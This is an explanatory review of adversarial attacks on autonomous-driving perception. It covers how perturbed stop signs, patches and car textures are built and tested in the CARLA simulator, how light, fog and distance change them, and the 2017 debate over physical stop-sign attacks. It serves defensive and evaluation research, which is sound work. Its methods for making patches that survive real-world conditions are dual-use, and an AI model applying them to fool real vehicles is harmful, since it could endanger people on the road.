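# Simulated adversarial examples for autonomous driving: rendering, sensing and transfer to the real world

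## Adversarial examples and the path from a painted surface to a vehicle's decision

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a machine-learning model makes an error on it. In computer vision the input is an image, and the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey of 94 attacks, give the example of a stop sign photograph that an image classifier labels a speed limit sign after faint, carefully computed noise is added. Autonomous vehicles depend on such models to find signs, cars and pedestrians, so researchers want to know whether someone at the roadside could cause the same error with paint or a printed sticker. Testing this with real cars is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. Much of the work therefore takes place in driving simulators,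 where a virtual camera films the altered object in a virtual street.

### The perturbation and the attacker

The perturbation, written d here, is the change that the attacker makes. In the formulation that Guesmi and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the smallest d that changes the model's output:

minimise ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original image and f is the model. This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong output will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong output t, so the condition becomes f(x + d) = t. For example, an attacker who wants a car to drive through a junction may need the model to output "speed limit", not just any label other than "stop sign".

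Researchers often measure the size of d by its l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. A digital colour image stores three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. A bound of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. But all the values can change at once, and an 800 by 600 image has 1.44 million of them.

A well-known explanation of why such small changes work depends on the number of inputs. A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs. If the attacker shifts each input by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values, and this total grows with the number of inputs. In a worked example from the survey, adding or subtracting 0.5 at each input of a simple classifier raises the probability of one class from 12% to 82%.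 Guesmi and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on this explanation; others attribute the effect to gaps in the training data.

An attacker needs information about the model to work out which way to change each pixel. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each pixel value affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks this access, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists three ways to work without it: querying the model many times, building a surrogate model to attack instead, and relying on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made against one model to cause errors in another. White-box tests show what a well-informed attacker could do, but an outsider attacking a commercial car is probably closer to the black-box case.

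Attackers also differ in where they can place the perturbation. A patch is confined to a flat region such as a sticker, a sign or a billboard, while an adversarial texture covers the surface of a three-dimensional object such as a car. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between physical attacks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) points out that much earlier work kept the perturbation to a small part of the scene but let the values inside it change without limit, which often produced garish patterns that a passer-by would notice.

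### Object detectors and two measures of success

A classifier gives one label to a whole image. This is not enough for driving, so driving systems use object detectors, which output a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. It can miss an object, give it the wrong label, draw its box in the wrong place, or output a box where there is nothing.

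One of two numbers that recur in the literature on such failures is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of views in which the attack produces the intended error. If a camera records 200 frames while approaching an altered stop sign and the detector misses the sign in 150 of them, the ASR is 75%. The rate might be quite different if the recording began farther away, so an ASR means little without the distances, angles and weather in which it was measured.

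AP50 measures a detector's accuracy over a set of images, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100%. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. The evaluator sorts all predicted boxes by confidence, works down the list, and averages the share of correct boxes over the different shares of real objects found. A successful attack lowers AP50 and raises ASR.

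Xu and colleagues placed a picture on a flat rectangle in each of 20 simulated street scenes and ran a detector for vehicles and pedestrians. AP50 was 43.29% with the harmless picture and 4.22% after they perturbed it within the 8/255 bound. The attack increased the number of boxes on empty background from 15 to 110 and the number of missed objects from an already high 306 to 436. AP50 combines these errors into one figure, although they have very different consequences for a car. A phantom pedestrian may cause needless braking, while a missed pedestrian may lead to a collision.

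### Why the attacker controls surfaces and not pixels

A self-driving car is a cyber-physical system, in which computers read sensors and control machinery whose movement changes the next readings. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) describe a simple example in *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator of that name. A neural network assigns every pixel of the camera image to one of five categories, including road, lane marking and dynamic object. The software uses these labels to estimate the lane and mark obstacles. A planner then switches between a handful of states, such as following the road, turning left or stopping for a hazard, and sets a series of nearby points for the car to drive through. A controller converts those points into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the network labels a pedestrian's pixels as road, the software does not mark an obstacle and the planner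 does not trigger the hazard stop.

The image exists as a grid of numbers only inside this system, between the camera and the network. To edit it there, an attacker would have to break into the car's computer, and anyone who could do that would have more direct ways to cause harm. Guesmi and colleagues therefore consider it more realistic that an attacker has access to objects and surroundings outside the system, but not to its sensors or data. Such an attacker can put a sticker on a sign, hang a poster on a wall or repaint a car. In *Talk Proposal*, an early argument for testing attacks in CARLA, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) add that attackers usually cannot alter the sky, or even every part of their chosen object, without arousing suspicion.

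They also raise an obvious objection to this whole line of research, which is that an attacker could simply knock the stop sign over. They reply that we should not underestimate how far attackers will go. Perhaps a better reply is that people notice a fallen sign and put it back up, whereas a faint perturbation could stay in place for months. That advantage holds only if the perturbation still works in the physical world.

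### The path in one formula

Xu and colleagues write the route from the attacker's design to the model's output as a chain of functions:

y = f(c(p(x + d), e))

In the stop sign example, the innermost bracket contains x + d. The design x is the image file for the face of the sign, and the perturbation d is what the attacker adds to it. Their sum is the file that goes to the printer. A bound such as 8/255 applies to this file, not to the photograph that a car's camera takes later.

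The printer is p, and p(x + d) is the printed sheet. Printers do not reproduce colours exactly, so two slightly different shades in the file may print as the same shade, or both may shift towards a third.

The surroundings, e, are everything else in the scene, such as the low sun, a tree's shadow across the upper half of the sign, the rain, or a van that hides one corner. The attacker can choose the location but, in this formula, cannot control e. An environmental transform is any change in a surface's appearance caused by light, shadow, weather, distance, angle or occlusion.

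The camera, c, combines the printed sign and its surroundings into one image. It includes the lens, the sensor and the processing that turns raw sensor readings into a colour picture. Each of these can blur, clip or recolour the pattern.

The last function, f, is the model, and y is its output, in this case a list of boxes. The attack succeeds if the list contains no stop sign or has a speed limit sign in its place.

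In the same notation, an attack on pixels is y = f(c(p(x), e) + d). The perturbation d is added after the camera captures the image, so printing, weather and the lens don't affect it, and the attacker can change any pixel in the frame, including the sky. Xu and colleagues tested how much this difference matters, using six photographs and a standard image classifier. They used projected gradient descent, a white-box method that improves the perturbation in small repeated steps, with the bound at 8/255. The classifier got none of the six right when given the altered files directly, and three right when the researchers printed the files, photographed the prints with a phone and submitted those photographs. It got five of the unaltered pictures right, whether as files or as prints. The sample is small, but it shows clearly enough that printing and photography removed much of the attack's effect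 without reducing the classifier's ordinary performance. A second version of the attack, which took the photographed prints into account while computing d, reduced the number of prints classified correctly to zero.

### CARLA and the rendered frame

Most of the simulated experiments in this field use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built on Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine. One program, the server, runs the physics and draws the scene. The researcher's own program, the client, sends it steering, throttle and brake commands or changes the weather, and receives sensor readings in return. A rendered frame is the picture that the engine computes from the shapes of the objects, their textures, the lights, and the position of a virtual camera. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference* for the Unreal Engine 4 versions, the default frame is 800 by 600 pixels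 with a horizontal view of 90 degrees, so a sign 75 centimetres wide spans about 30 pixels from 10 metres away and 7 or 8 from 40. Optional effects imitate a real camera's grain, lens flare and automatic exposure. Along with the frame, the simulator can supply the camera's position and rotation, the distance to the surface behind every pixel, the class and individual identity of the object there, and the location and bounding box of every vehicle and pedestrian, all more precisely than a photographer could measure them. These labels are exact because CARLA attaches a class tag to each object on creation, an advantage over real data that *SELMA* (2022), a paper on a large CARLA dataset, highlights. Exact labels do not, however, make the simulated paint reflect light as real paint does. CARLA's documentation now describes version 1.0, which renders on Unreal Engine 5.8 and for which TIER IV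 (2026), a company that develops the Autoware driving software, announced support in November 2026. Xu and colleagues worked with Unreal Engine 4, so repeating their test on the current version would produce somewhat different frames.

### Realistic attacks and three open questions

A simulator lets a researcher put d back on the surface of an object, where the formula has it. On this basis, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, define an attack as realistic if it passes through the same end-to-end processing as the ordinary inputs of the model under test. They divide this processing into four stages, starting with the physical object and ending with recognition. Projected gradient descent on pixels enters only at the recognition stage, which in their view makes it too powerful to be a fair test of a defence. They show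 a patch pasted onto a finished image of a pavement, where the patch lacks the shadow that covers the pavement. When the simulator renders the patch with the rest of the scene, the shadow covers the patch too.

The definition concerns only the route. The perturbation can be easy to see, an attacker may have no reason to use it, and the simulated route need not closely resemble the real one. A crude simulator with flat lighting would satisfy the definition as long as both the attack and the ordinary inputs went through it. CARLA draws a texture without printing it, so p is missing from the simulated path unless researchers add a model of the printer.

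Three questions follow from this. The first is whether the perturbation still works after shadow, rain, distance and the camera have altered it. Judging by the photographed prints, this probably depends heavily on whether the attacker allowed for these effects when computing d. That is difficult in a simulator like CARLA, because its renderer does not output how a change to the texture would alter each pixel of the frame.

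Researchers need many well-labelled adversarial examples to train and test defences, but producing them with real objects is prohibitively expensive. Liu and colleagues applied an adversarial texture to a simulated Tesla Model 3, which a model classified as an orange. To test this on the road, they would have had to paint a real car and repaint it after each round of improvements.

Xu and colleagues report that Black Hat, a large security conference, has been reluctant to accept work on attacks against cameras, on the grounds that most of industry sees no effect from them. Early evidence from Cornelius and colleagues on whether attacks carry over between real objects and simulation is mixed. Their printed T-shirt led a detector to label its wearer a bird with 98% confidence. When they copied the pattern onto a pedestrian in CARLA, the detector again output "bird" with 98% confidence, but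 only from a limited set of camera positions and angles. This tested transfer from a real shirt to the simulator, whereas a judgement about real cars needs evidence of transfer from the simulator to real objects. The difference between a result in simulation and the result of the same test on real objects is called the sim-to-real gap.

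## Placing the perturbation in the simulated scene

A patch design is an image file that can be placed in a simulated street in several ways, which differ in how much the scene's light and geometry affect the patch before the model receives the frame. Liu and colleagues use a shaded pavement to illustrate the two extremes, a plain overlay pasted onto the finished frame and a rendered patch drawn with the scene. Between them they place a colour-matched overlay, for which a program adjusts the patch's colours to the scene before pasting it. They compare only appearance and leave a large study of how well each kind of attack works to future research.

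### Plain overlay

To paste a patch convincingly, the program needs the positions of the patch's four corners in the frame. From these it computes a homography, the rule that relates points on a flat surface to points in a picture of that surface taken from an angle. For each pixel inside the corners, the program then uses the homography to find the matching point on the patch and replaces the pixel's colour with the colour at that point.

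A plain overlay gives the patch the right outline but doesn't match the scene's lighting. For example, a part of the patch with a reflectance of 0.8 reflects 80% of the light that reaches it. If that part lies in shade and receives 0.3 of full light, it should appear at 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly white surface in full light. The overlay shows it at 0.8.

The overlay also exaggerates the contrast within the patch by the same factor. A neighbouring part with a reflectance of 0.7 should appear at 0.21, which is 0.03 darker, but the overlay makes it 0.10 darker. A perturbation consists of such differences, so in this example the model receives it at more than three times the correct strength.

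### Colour-matched overlay

Threet, Busho and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks in Simulated Environments*, introduced a method that corrects for the light, along with a dataset called Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT). The name refers to APRICOT, an earlier collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. According to Liu and colleagues, DAPRICOT uses CARLA with custom-made objects and works as follows:

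1. The researcher places a flat green board in the scene, where the patch will go.
2. The engine renders the board like any other object, with whatever shade falls on it.
3. A program compares the board's known colour with its colour in the frame, and estimates how the scene changed it.
4. The program applies the same change to the patch and pastes the result over the green area.

In the example above, a green board with a reflectance of 0.5 would appear at 0.15. The ratio of 0.15 to 0.5 is 0.3, so the program correctly darkens the 0.8 part of the patch to 0.24.

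The green also marks the area to fill. Armory's *Scenarios*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing attacks and defences, describes DAPRICOT as having 15 scenes, each with three board shapes, three distances, three heights and three camera angles. These combine to make 1,215 images. The lighting information comes with the images, so anyone can insert a new patch without running a simulator. This is an advantage over APRICOT, whose patches are fixed in the photographs.

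A green board is a limited measuring instrument, however. It reflects little red or blue light, so it reveals little about how a low evening sun changes those colours. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, use a more general correction for patterns painted on a simulated road. For each frame they calibrate the relationship

colour in the frame = C × painted colour + b

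where C is a 3 × 3 matrix and b is a set of three offsets, one each for red, green and blue. The matrix allows the amount of red in the paint to affect the green in the frame, and the offsets can represent light that haze adds to everything. This makes twelve unknown numbers. Each known colour supplies three equations, so the calibration needs at least four different colours.

Even an accurate correction fails when it is applied uniformly to a patch that is partly in shadow. If a patch of uniform reflectance 0.8 is half in full sun and half in the shade of the earlier example, the average light is 0.65, so a program with a single correction shows the whole patch at 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52.

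| Method | Sunlit half | Shaded half |
|---|---|---|
| Plain overlay | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Colour-matched overlay, one correction | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Rendered patch | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The average brightness is now right, but the brightness of each half is wrong and the shadow's edge has disappeared. A program could keep the edge by measuring the green board pixel by pixel, but it would still reproduce glossy reflections poorly, because they depend on the surface as well as the light. In the pavement scene, Liu and colleagues find the DAPRICOT patch better than the plain overlay but still see artefacts in it. They add that the method cannot wrap a pattern around a three-dimensional object.

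### Rendered patch

Both problems disappear if the engine draws the patch itself. CARLA's *release 0.9.13* (2021) made this much easier by letting a client program replace an object's texture while the simulation runs. The announcement lists adversarial attacks on neural networks as one use. Researchers call this feature texture streaming, and CARLA's *Tutorials* for the Unreal Engine 5 version still include it.

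CARLA's *Change textures through the API* explains how to replace an object's texture. The client gets the names of all objects in the scene from the server, and the researcher picks one, such as an apartment building. The client then creates an empty texture of the right width and height, sets each pixel's red, green and blue values from an image file, and sends the texture to the server with the object's name and the property to replace. This property is usually the diffuse colour, the colour that a surface scatters evenly in all directions. To edit the original texture instead of replacing it, the researcher has to export it from the Unreal Editor, which requires building CARLA from source.

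Liu and colleagues put a green placeholder board in the scene, as DAPRICOT does, but then stream the adversarial patch onto the board as its texture. The engine therefore computes the patch's shadow, lighting and reflections as it does for the pavement around it. If a pedestrian walks in front of the board, the engine hides the part of the patch behind them, so no separate program has to work out which pixels to cover. Because the texture can change between frames, Liu and colleagues also suggest streaming for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

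### Wrapping a texture around an object

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) is a system for testing attacks in Unreal Engine 5, with scenes and objects taken from CARLA. Placing a perturbation on a flat board requires matching only four corners, but the Audi e-tron model that ALLUDE uses to test car textures has 23,145 faces.

The texture of such a car is still a flat image. UV mapping links it to the surface by giving each corner of each triangle the coordinates, u and v, of a point in the image. Both usually run from 0 at one edge to 1 at the opposite edge. To colour a point inside a triangle, the engine blends the coordinates of the three corners according to how close the point is to each. For example, if the corners have the coordinates (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), the centre of the triangle has (0.3, 0.5). In a texture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, this is about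 614 columns across and 1,024 rows down.

Whoever builds the 3D model decides how to cut its surface into pieces and lay them flat, so two models of the same car can have different layouts. In CARLA's layout of the e-tron, the left and right sides share one area of the texture, so anything painted on the left door appears mirrored on the right door. A real attacker could paint the two sides differently, so tests with this layout may understate what an attack on a real car could achieve.

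Phute and colleagues wanted to test three published car textures made for a layout with a separate area for each side. CARLA's layout would have scrambled them, so the researchers copied the coordinates from one model to the other, triangle by triangle, and rendered a test texture to check the result. They also had to flip the vertical coordinate, which is easy to miss. The code example in CARLA's release announcement makes this flip by reversing the order of the image's rows, but the one in the tutorial does not.

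UV mapping also affects how much of a perturbation reaches the camera, because a limit such as 8/255 applies to the texture, not the frame. Suppose a 2,048-pixel-wide texture stretches once along the side of the e-tron, which is 4.86 metres long, and another of the same size covers a sign 75 centimetres wide. With CARLA's default camera at a distance of 10 metres, one pixel of the frame covers a square of about 2.5 centimetres. That square contains about 110 texture pixels on the car and about 4,700 on the sign, which the engine reduces to one colour. If each texture pixel went up or down by 8 at random, the average would typically move by about 0.8 on the car and 0.1 on the sign. An attacker can avoid most of this loss by using larger blocks of colour, but the right block size differs between the two objects.

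The object's material also affects the size of the perturbation. If the material multiplies the texture by a tint that halves its brightness, a change of 8 becomes a change of 4, and shade can reduce it further. Phute and colleagues perturb differently named material properties on different objects, and they perturb only the clothes of a pedestrian and only the face of a stop sign. They conclude that the same limit on the texture produces different effective limits at the detector, which may explain part of the large differences in attack success they measured between types of object.

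### Do overlays exaggerate attacks?

Phute and colleagues argue that tests with overlays overestimate the strength of attacks and underestimate the strength of defences. One reason they give is that the program has to find the patch's corners again in every frame, and an error of a couple of pixels can change the patch's appearance considerably. The patch can then slide or stretch as the car approaches, which a poster on a real wall does not do. The error matters most at a distance. Two pixels are about 7% of the width of a sign that spans 30 pixels at 10 metres, but more than a quarter of its width at 40 metres.

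There is good evidence that such errors occur. poloclub's *Homography-based Method to Compute Green Screen Coordinates* (2023), a small program from the same Georgia Tech research group, repairs the corner positions in a set of CARLA videos that Armory uses to test pedestrian tracking. The group had noticed that in some frames the recorded corners were not stationary in the virtual world, so a patch placed there would appear to move. The program uses one frame with accurate corners to compute the corners in all the others. In Armory, the attacker is supposed to keep the texture constant throughout a video, and drifting corners defeat the purpose of that rule.

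But this looks more like a mistake in particular datasets than an inherent flaw in overlays. A program can calculate the board's corners in every frame from the simulator's exact positions for the camera and the board. In tests on single images, the patch can't drift because there is only one frame.

It is also unclear whether drift favours the attacker. A tracker follows objects from frame to frame, so a sliding patch might confuse it in a way that a printed poster could not. But a finely computed pattern may need exact placement, in which case drift would weaken it. Phute and colleagues illustrate the misalignment but do not measure its effect on attack success, so their claim that it leads to overestimates is plausible but untested.

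Their other reason is that an overlay does not respond properly to light. The calculation for the shaded patch supports this, since the overlay exaggerated the contrast more than threefold. However, cameras adjust to dim scenes, and if automatic exposure makes everything in the shaded street four times brighter, the two parts of the rendered patch appear at 0.96 and 0.84. That difference of 0.12 is slightly larger than the 0.10 of a plain overlay, so the overlay now understates the attack. In Phute and colleagues' own results, a texture of random noise left a car fully detectable at noon but almost undetectable at dusk, so a change of light can strengthen a pattern's effect as well as weaken it.

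Phute and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attacks stopped working once researchers inserted the texture into the simulation. This stronger evidence shows that an overlay's success is a poor guide to how the same patch would perform on a real wall. The model may still be vulnerable, because an attacker who accounts for the scene's lighting when computing the patch might find one that works. An overlay test can therefore underestimate the danger to the model even when it overestimates how well a particular patch works.

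They also overgeneralize about current practice when they write that researchers add patches to scenes after rendering instead of inserting them into the simulation. Liu and colleagues had inserted patches into the simulation four years earlier, and the dataset generator *CARLA-GeAR* also does so, placing them on billboards and the backs of trucks.

Overlays also pass gradients, which rendered patches do not. A gradient shows how each input value should change to alter the output, and the most efficient attacks depend on it. In Yang and colleagues' formula, a small change in the painted colour changes the colour in the frame by C times that amount, so the program can work backwards from the driving model's output to the paint. CARLA's renderer provides no gradients, so an attacker who relies on the engine alone has to try patterns one by one. Yang and colleagues' method found stronger attacks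 than an earlier method that ran 1,000 simulations to find an attack, and it needed at most about a tenth as many runs.

For their final results, though, they placed the computed pattern on the road in CARLA and let the simulated car drive over it, rather than relying on the overlay. Using the overlay to find a pattern and the renderer to test it seems sensible. It also limits the effect of errors in the overlay, since a pattern that works only as an overlay will fail the test.

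Overlays are also useful where there is no engine to draw the patch, as with photographs of real streets. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) paste patches onto road signs and correct each patch for the sign's position, angle and lighting. They warn that evaluations using plain overlays, without these corrections, may be misleading.

### What the engine simplifies

A rendered patch is subject to the simulator's approximation of the environment, including its simplified materials. A real car's paint has several layers, including a clear coat, and a vinyl sticker on top has its own gloss. CARLA's *Material customization* describes the paint of a car body through a few adjustable properties, such as a base colour, a tint whose visibility depends on the viewing angle, and a texture of dust. If a researcher applies a patch to the colour property alone, the patch keeps the shine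 of the material beneath it, so a paper poster on a simulated car would gleam like car paint. CARLA also lets programs replace other properties, including the normal map, an image that imitates small bumps by changing the direction in which each point of the surface appears to face. Researchers can use these properties to make a simulated sticker look more realistic, but they need to know how the real one reflects light.

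Lighting is also approximate, because an engine that has to produce many frames a second cannot follow every ray of light as it bounces around a street. Liu and colleagues list the settings CARLA offers, including the position and colour of the sun, the colour and intensity of light from the sky, and ambient occlusion, a quick way of darkening corners and crevices that light reaches less easily. In the worked example, the patch in the shade received 0.3 of full light. On a real street, some of that light would have bounced off nearby walls and vehicles, so a red van parked next to the patch would give it a reddish cast. A fast approximation may get the brightness about right but miss this change in colour.

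Graphics hardware usually stores game textures in compressed form to save memory, which can also change the texture before lighting is applied. A common format, BC1, divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and allows each block at most four colours, two of which are mixtures of the other two. It stores red and blue in 32 levels, about 8 apart on a scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation limited to 8/255 is about as small as the format's rounding error, so compression could remove much of it. Real paint is not compressed, so an attack that failed for this reason in a simulator might still work on a street.

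Filtering determines what happens when many texture pixels fall within one pixel of the frame, as on the distant sign. Engines commonly store a series of smaller copies of each texture, called mipmaps, and use a smaller copy when the object is farther away. This is fast, but it can blur a surface more than a real lens would, especially at shallow viewing angles. Without mipmaps, the engine may sample only a few of the texture pixels, which makes fine patterns flicker as the camera moves. CARLA's texture tutorial mentions neither compression nor filtering, so anyone testing a faint perturbation should compare a close-up frame with the original file before drawing conclusions from a failed attack.

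The way the computer saves the frame can also change how bright the patch looks. Image files normally store brightness on a curved scale called sRGB, which gives more steps to dark tones. Phute and colleagues found that Unreal Engine applied this conversion automatically on Windows, but not on Linux servers without a display, where most researchers run their experiments. The part of the patch that should have a brightness of 0.24 has a pixel value of about 134 with the conversion and 61 without it. The same scene and patch are therefore much darker on these servers than on Windows, unless the researcher switches the conversion on, as Phute and colleagues did.

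## Light, weather, distance and viewing angle

A rendered patch looks different when the weather or the camera's position changes. In a simulator, researchers can set these conditions with a few numbers and repeat the same test at noon, in fog or from farther away. The results depend on how the engine models each condition and on what the researchers compare the patch with.

### Sun, cloud, rain and fog

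Liu and colleagues list cloudiness, precipitation and fog among CARLA's settings. For ALLUDE, Phute and colleagues build nine conditions from standard parts of Unreal Engine: a clear sky at noon, dusk and night, and rain and fog, each at light, medium and heavy levels.

In a simulator, the sun is a single light source with an adjustable angle, colour and intensity. When it is at an angle h above the horizon, a flat road receives sin h of its full strength, and an upright sign that faces it receives cos h. At 60 degrees, the sign gets 0.50 and the road 0.87. At 10 degrees, the sign gets 0.98 and the road 0.17, so the sign receives almost six times as much direct sunlight as the road. A sign that faces away from a low sun gets only light from the sky and nearby surfaces. Low sunlight is also redder, because it passes through more air, which scatters blue light out of the beam. A perturbation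 that relies on differences in blue therefore loses more contrast at dusk than one that relies on differences in red.

At night, headlights are a more important light source than the sky. Real stop signs are retroreflective, so they send a headlight beam back towards the car, whereas an ordinary sticker scatters it. The sticker would therefore look dark against the bright sign. A simulation reproduces this contrast only if the sign's simulated material includes retroreflection.

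Thick cloud blocks direct sunlight, leaving only diffuse light from the whole sky, and thinner cloud blocks part of it, so shadows vanish or soften. In the earlier example, a shadow darkened one half of a patch from 0.80 to 0.24. Under thick cloud the two halves would look about the same, so an attack is probably easier on an overcast day than on a sunny one.

ALLUDE simulates rain with particles that the engine releases above the scene and draws as streaks. For heavier rain, Phute and colleagues use more and faster drops, but they also thicken the fog, darken it slightly and dim the sun. Results in heavy rain therefore reflect all of these changes, and the drops may have the smallest effect.

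Rain also wets the road, which darkens the asphalt and makes it reflect the sky, headlights and bright objects beside it. A wet road hardly changes how a pattern on a sign looks, but glare can wash out a pattern painted on the road, and a puddle can show a second, upside-down copy of a billboard. CARLA has separate settings for falling rain and puddles, so researchers can test a wet road under a clear sky.

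Fog has the simplest mathematics. On the way from an object to the camera, every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the object's light. The droplets also scatter light from the surroundings into the camera. The usual model adds the two effects:

colour in the frame = object's colour × t + fog's colour × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βz)

Here z is the distance in metres, β is the density of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that arrives. When β is 0.03, a black object almost disappears at 100 metres, and t is 0.74 at 10 metres and 0.30 at 40 metres.

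If fog has a brightness of 0.75, two parts of a patch with brightnesses of 0.80 and 0.70 appear at 0.765 and 0.735 from 40 metres away, so their difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. Colours fade in the same way. A strong red with red, green and blue values of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05 becomes 0.64, 0.23 and 0.23 at 10 metres. At 40 metres it is 0.70, 0.54 and 0.54, a pale pink.

Unreal Engine's fog also thins with height, which matters little when the camera and the sign are both near the ground. Researchers can set the distance at which the fog begins, and it doesn't obscure signs nearer than that.

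Many studies imitate fog with an image filter instead. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, describe a fog filter that lowers the image's contrast and saturation. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), the program lays translucent white circles of random strength over the picture after pasting in the patch. Neither description involves distance. Ignoring distance is a fair shortcut for aerial photographs, in which everything on the ground is about equally far away. In a street scene, it can give a sign at 10 metres the same haze as a house at 100 metres.

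Researchers sometimes make simulated patches ignore the scene's lighting. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of patches and made them hard to optimise. The researchers considered modelling the colour change, but decided to make the patches emit their own colours instead. Such a patch still looks smaller with distance, as a real one would, but it is as bright at midnight as at noon, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of lighting.

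### Size and angle in the frame

The width of an object in the frame follows from similar triangles:

width in pixels = f × W / z

An object of width W at distance z spans fW/z pixels in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a frame N pixels wide with a horizontal viewing angle A, f = (N/2) / tan(A/2). CARLA's default camera has an 800-pixel-wide frame and a 90° viewing angle, so f = 400 / tan 45° = 400. A 75-centimetre sign therefore spans 400 × 0.75 / 10 = 30 pixels at 10 metres but only 10 pixels at 30 metres, where it covers one ninth of the image area.

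With a 30-degree view, f would be 1,493, and the same sign would span 30 pixels at 37 metres. A claim that an attack works "up to 10 metres" therefore means little without the camera's resolution and angle of view.

The formula used to calculate attack success rate (ASR) also affects the result. A car that approaches at constant speed from 40 metres to 10 spends two thirds of the time beyond 20 metres, where the sign is less than 15 pixels wide. The ASR over all frames of that recording therefore mostly reflects small, distant signs, some of which the detector might have missed even without the attack.

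A flat object also looks narrower when it turns away from the camera, an effect called foreshortening. Near the middle of the frame, its apparent width is roughly proportional to the cosine of the angle, so it loses 3% of its width at 15 degrees, 29% at 45 and 50% at 60. Its height stays about the same. At 10 metres, a sign turned by 60 degrees is about 15 pixels wide and 30 tall, so narrow vertical stripes merge while horizontal ones stay distinct. At close range, perspective also distorts the sign's shape. From 1.5 metres, the nearer edge of the same sign looks about one and a half times as tall as the farther edge.

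A sign that squarely faces a straight road does not narrow like this, even near the edge of the frame, because it stays parallel to the image plane of a forward-facing camera. Large angles matter more for the side of a parked car, a billboard alongside the road or a sign on a bend.

### The 2017 dispute over stop signs

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance might be enough to protect cars. They attacked YOLO, a fast object detector. For each of three attack methods, they printed 100 perturbed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, this was like viewing a real sign from a few metres away.

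At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those perturbed by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the perturbed ones. The attack had apparently stopped working, although by then YOLO was also missing most of the unaltered signs. But one attack on a sign classifier became stronger with distance, cutting the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues thought this was because its pattern was coarser. They concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance.

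They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector mistook one perturbed sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over many frames, so an error at one distance would not matter.

In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a reply that OpenAI published on 17 July, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary perturbations are fragile. Enlarging a perturbed picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 was enough for a classifier to recognise the cat again. A sign would appear to grow by about the same factor if the camera moved from 10 metres away to 9.98. But when Athalye optimised the perturbation over many random sizes, it fooled the classifier at all of them.

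Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this into expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many random image changes. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial textures and photographed each from 100 viewpoints. A classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two, and it labelled the baseball an espresso in 59. They also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

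These replies concerned classifiers, as did the road sign attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). In its drive-by tests, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 100% of the sampled frames for one altered stop sign and 84.8% for another. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

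They explained that the earlier test had cropped each sign from the frame and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. A sign that spans 10 pixels and one that spans 100 then reach the classifier at the same size, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are often slightly off, so the pattern also shifts inside them.

By December the same group had fooled detectors. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised patterns over frames from 12 videos of approaches to stop signs. All three patterns worked when inserted into videos, but two worked only occasionally as printed signs. The third, which was much more extreme, fooled Faster R-CNN as they drove past, though they warned that the sign's poor contrast with a tree behind it might have helped.

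In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) gave the clearest answer to the argument about majority votes. They used EOT to make three stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN, placed each one beside a real stop sign in a car park, and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away. The detector recognised the real sign in all 1,217 frames but recognised a perturbed sign as a stop sign in only one, so a majority vote would have repeated the error. It usually detected nothing where the perturbed sign stood, and in many frames it detected a person or a sports ball there.

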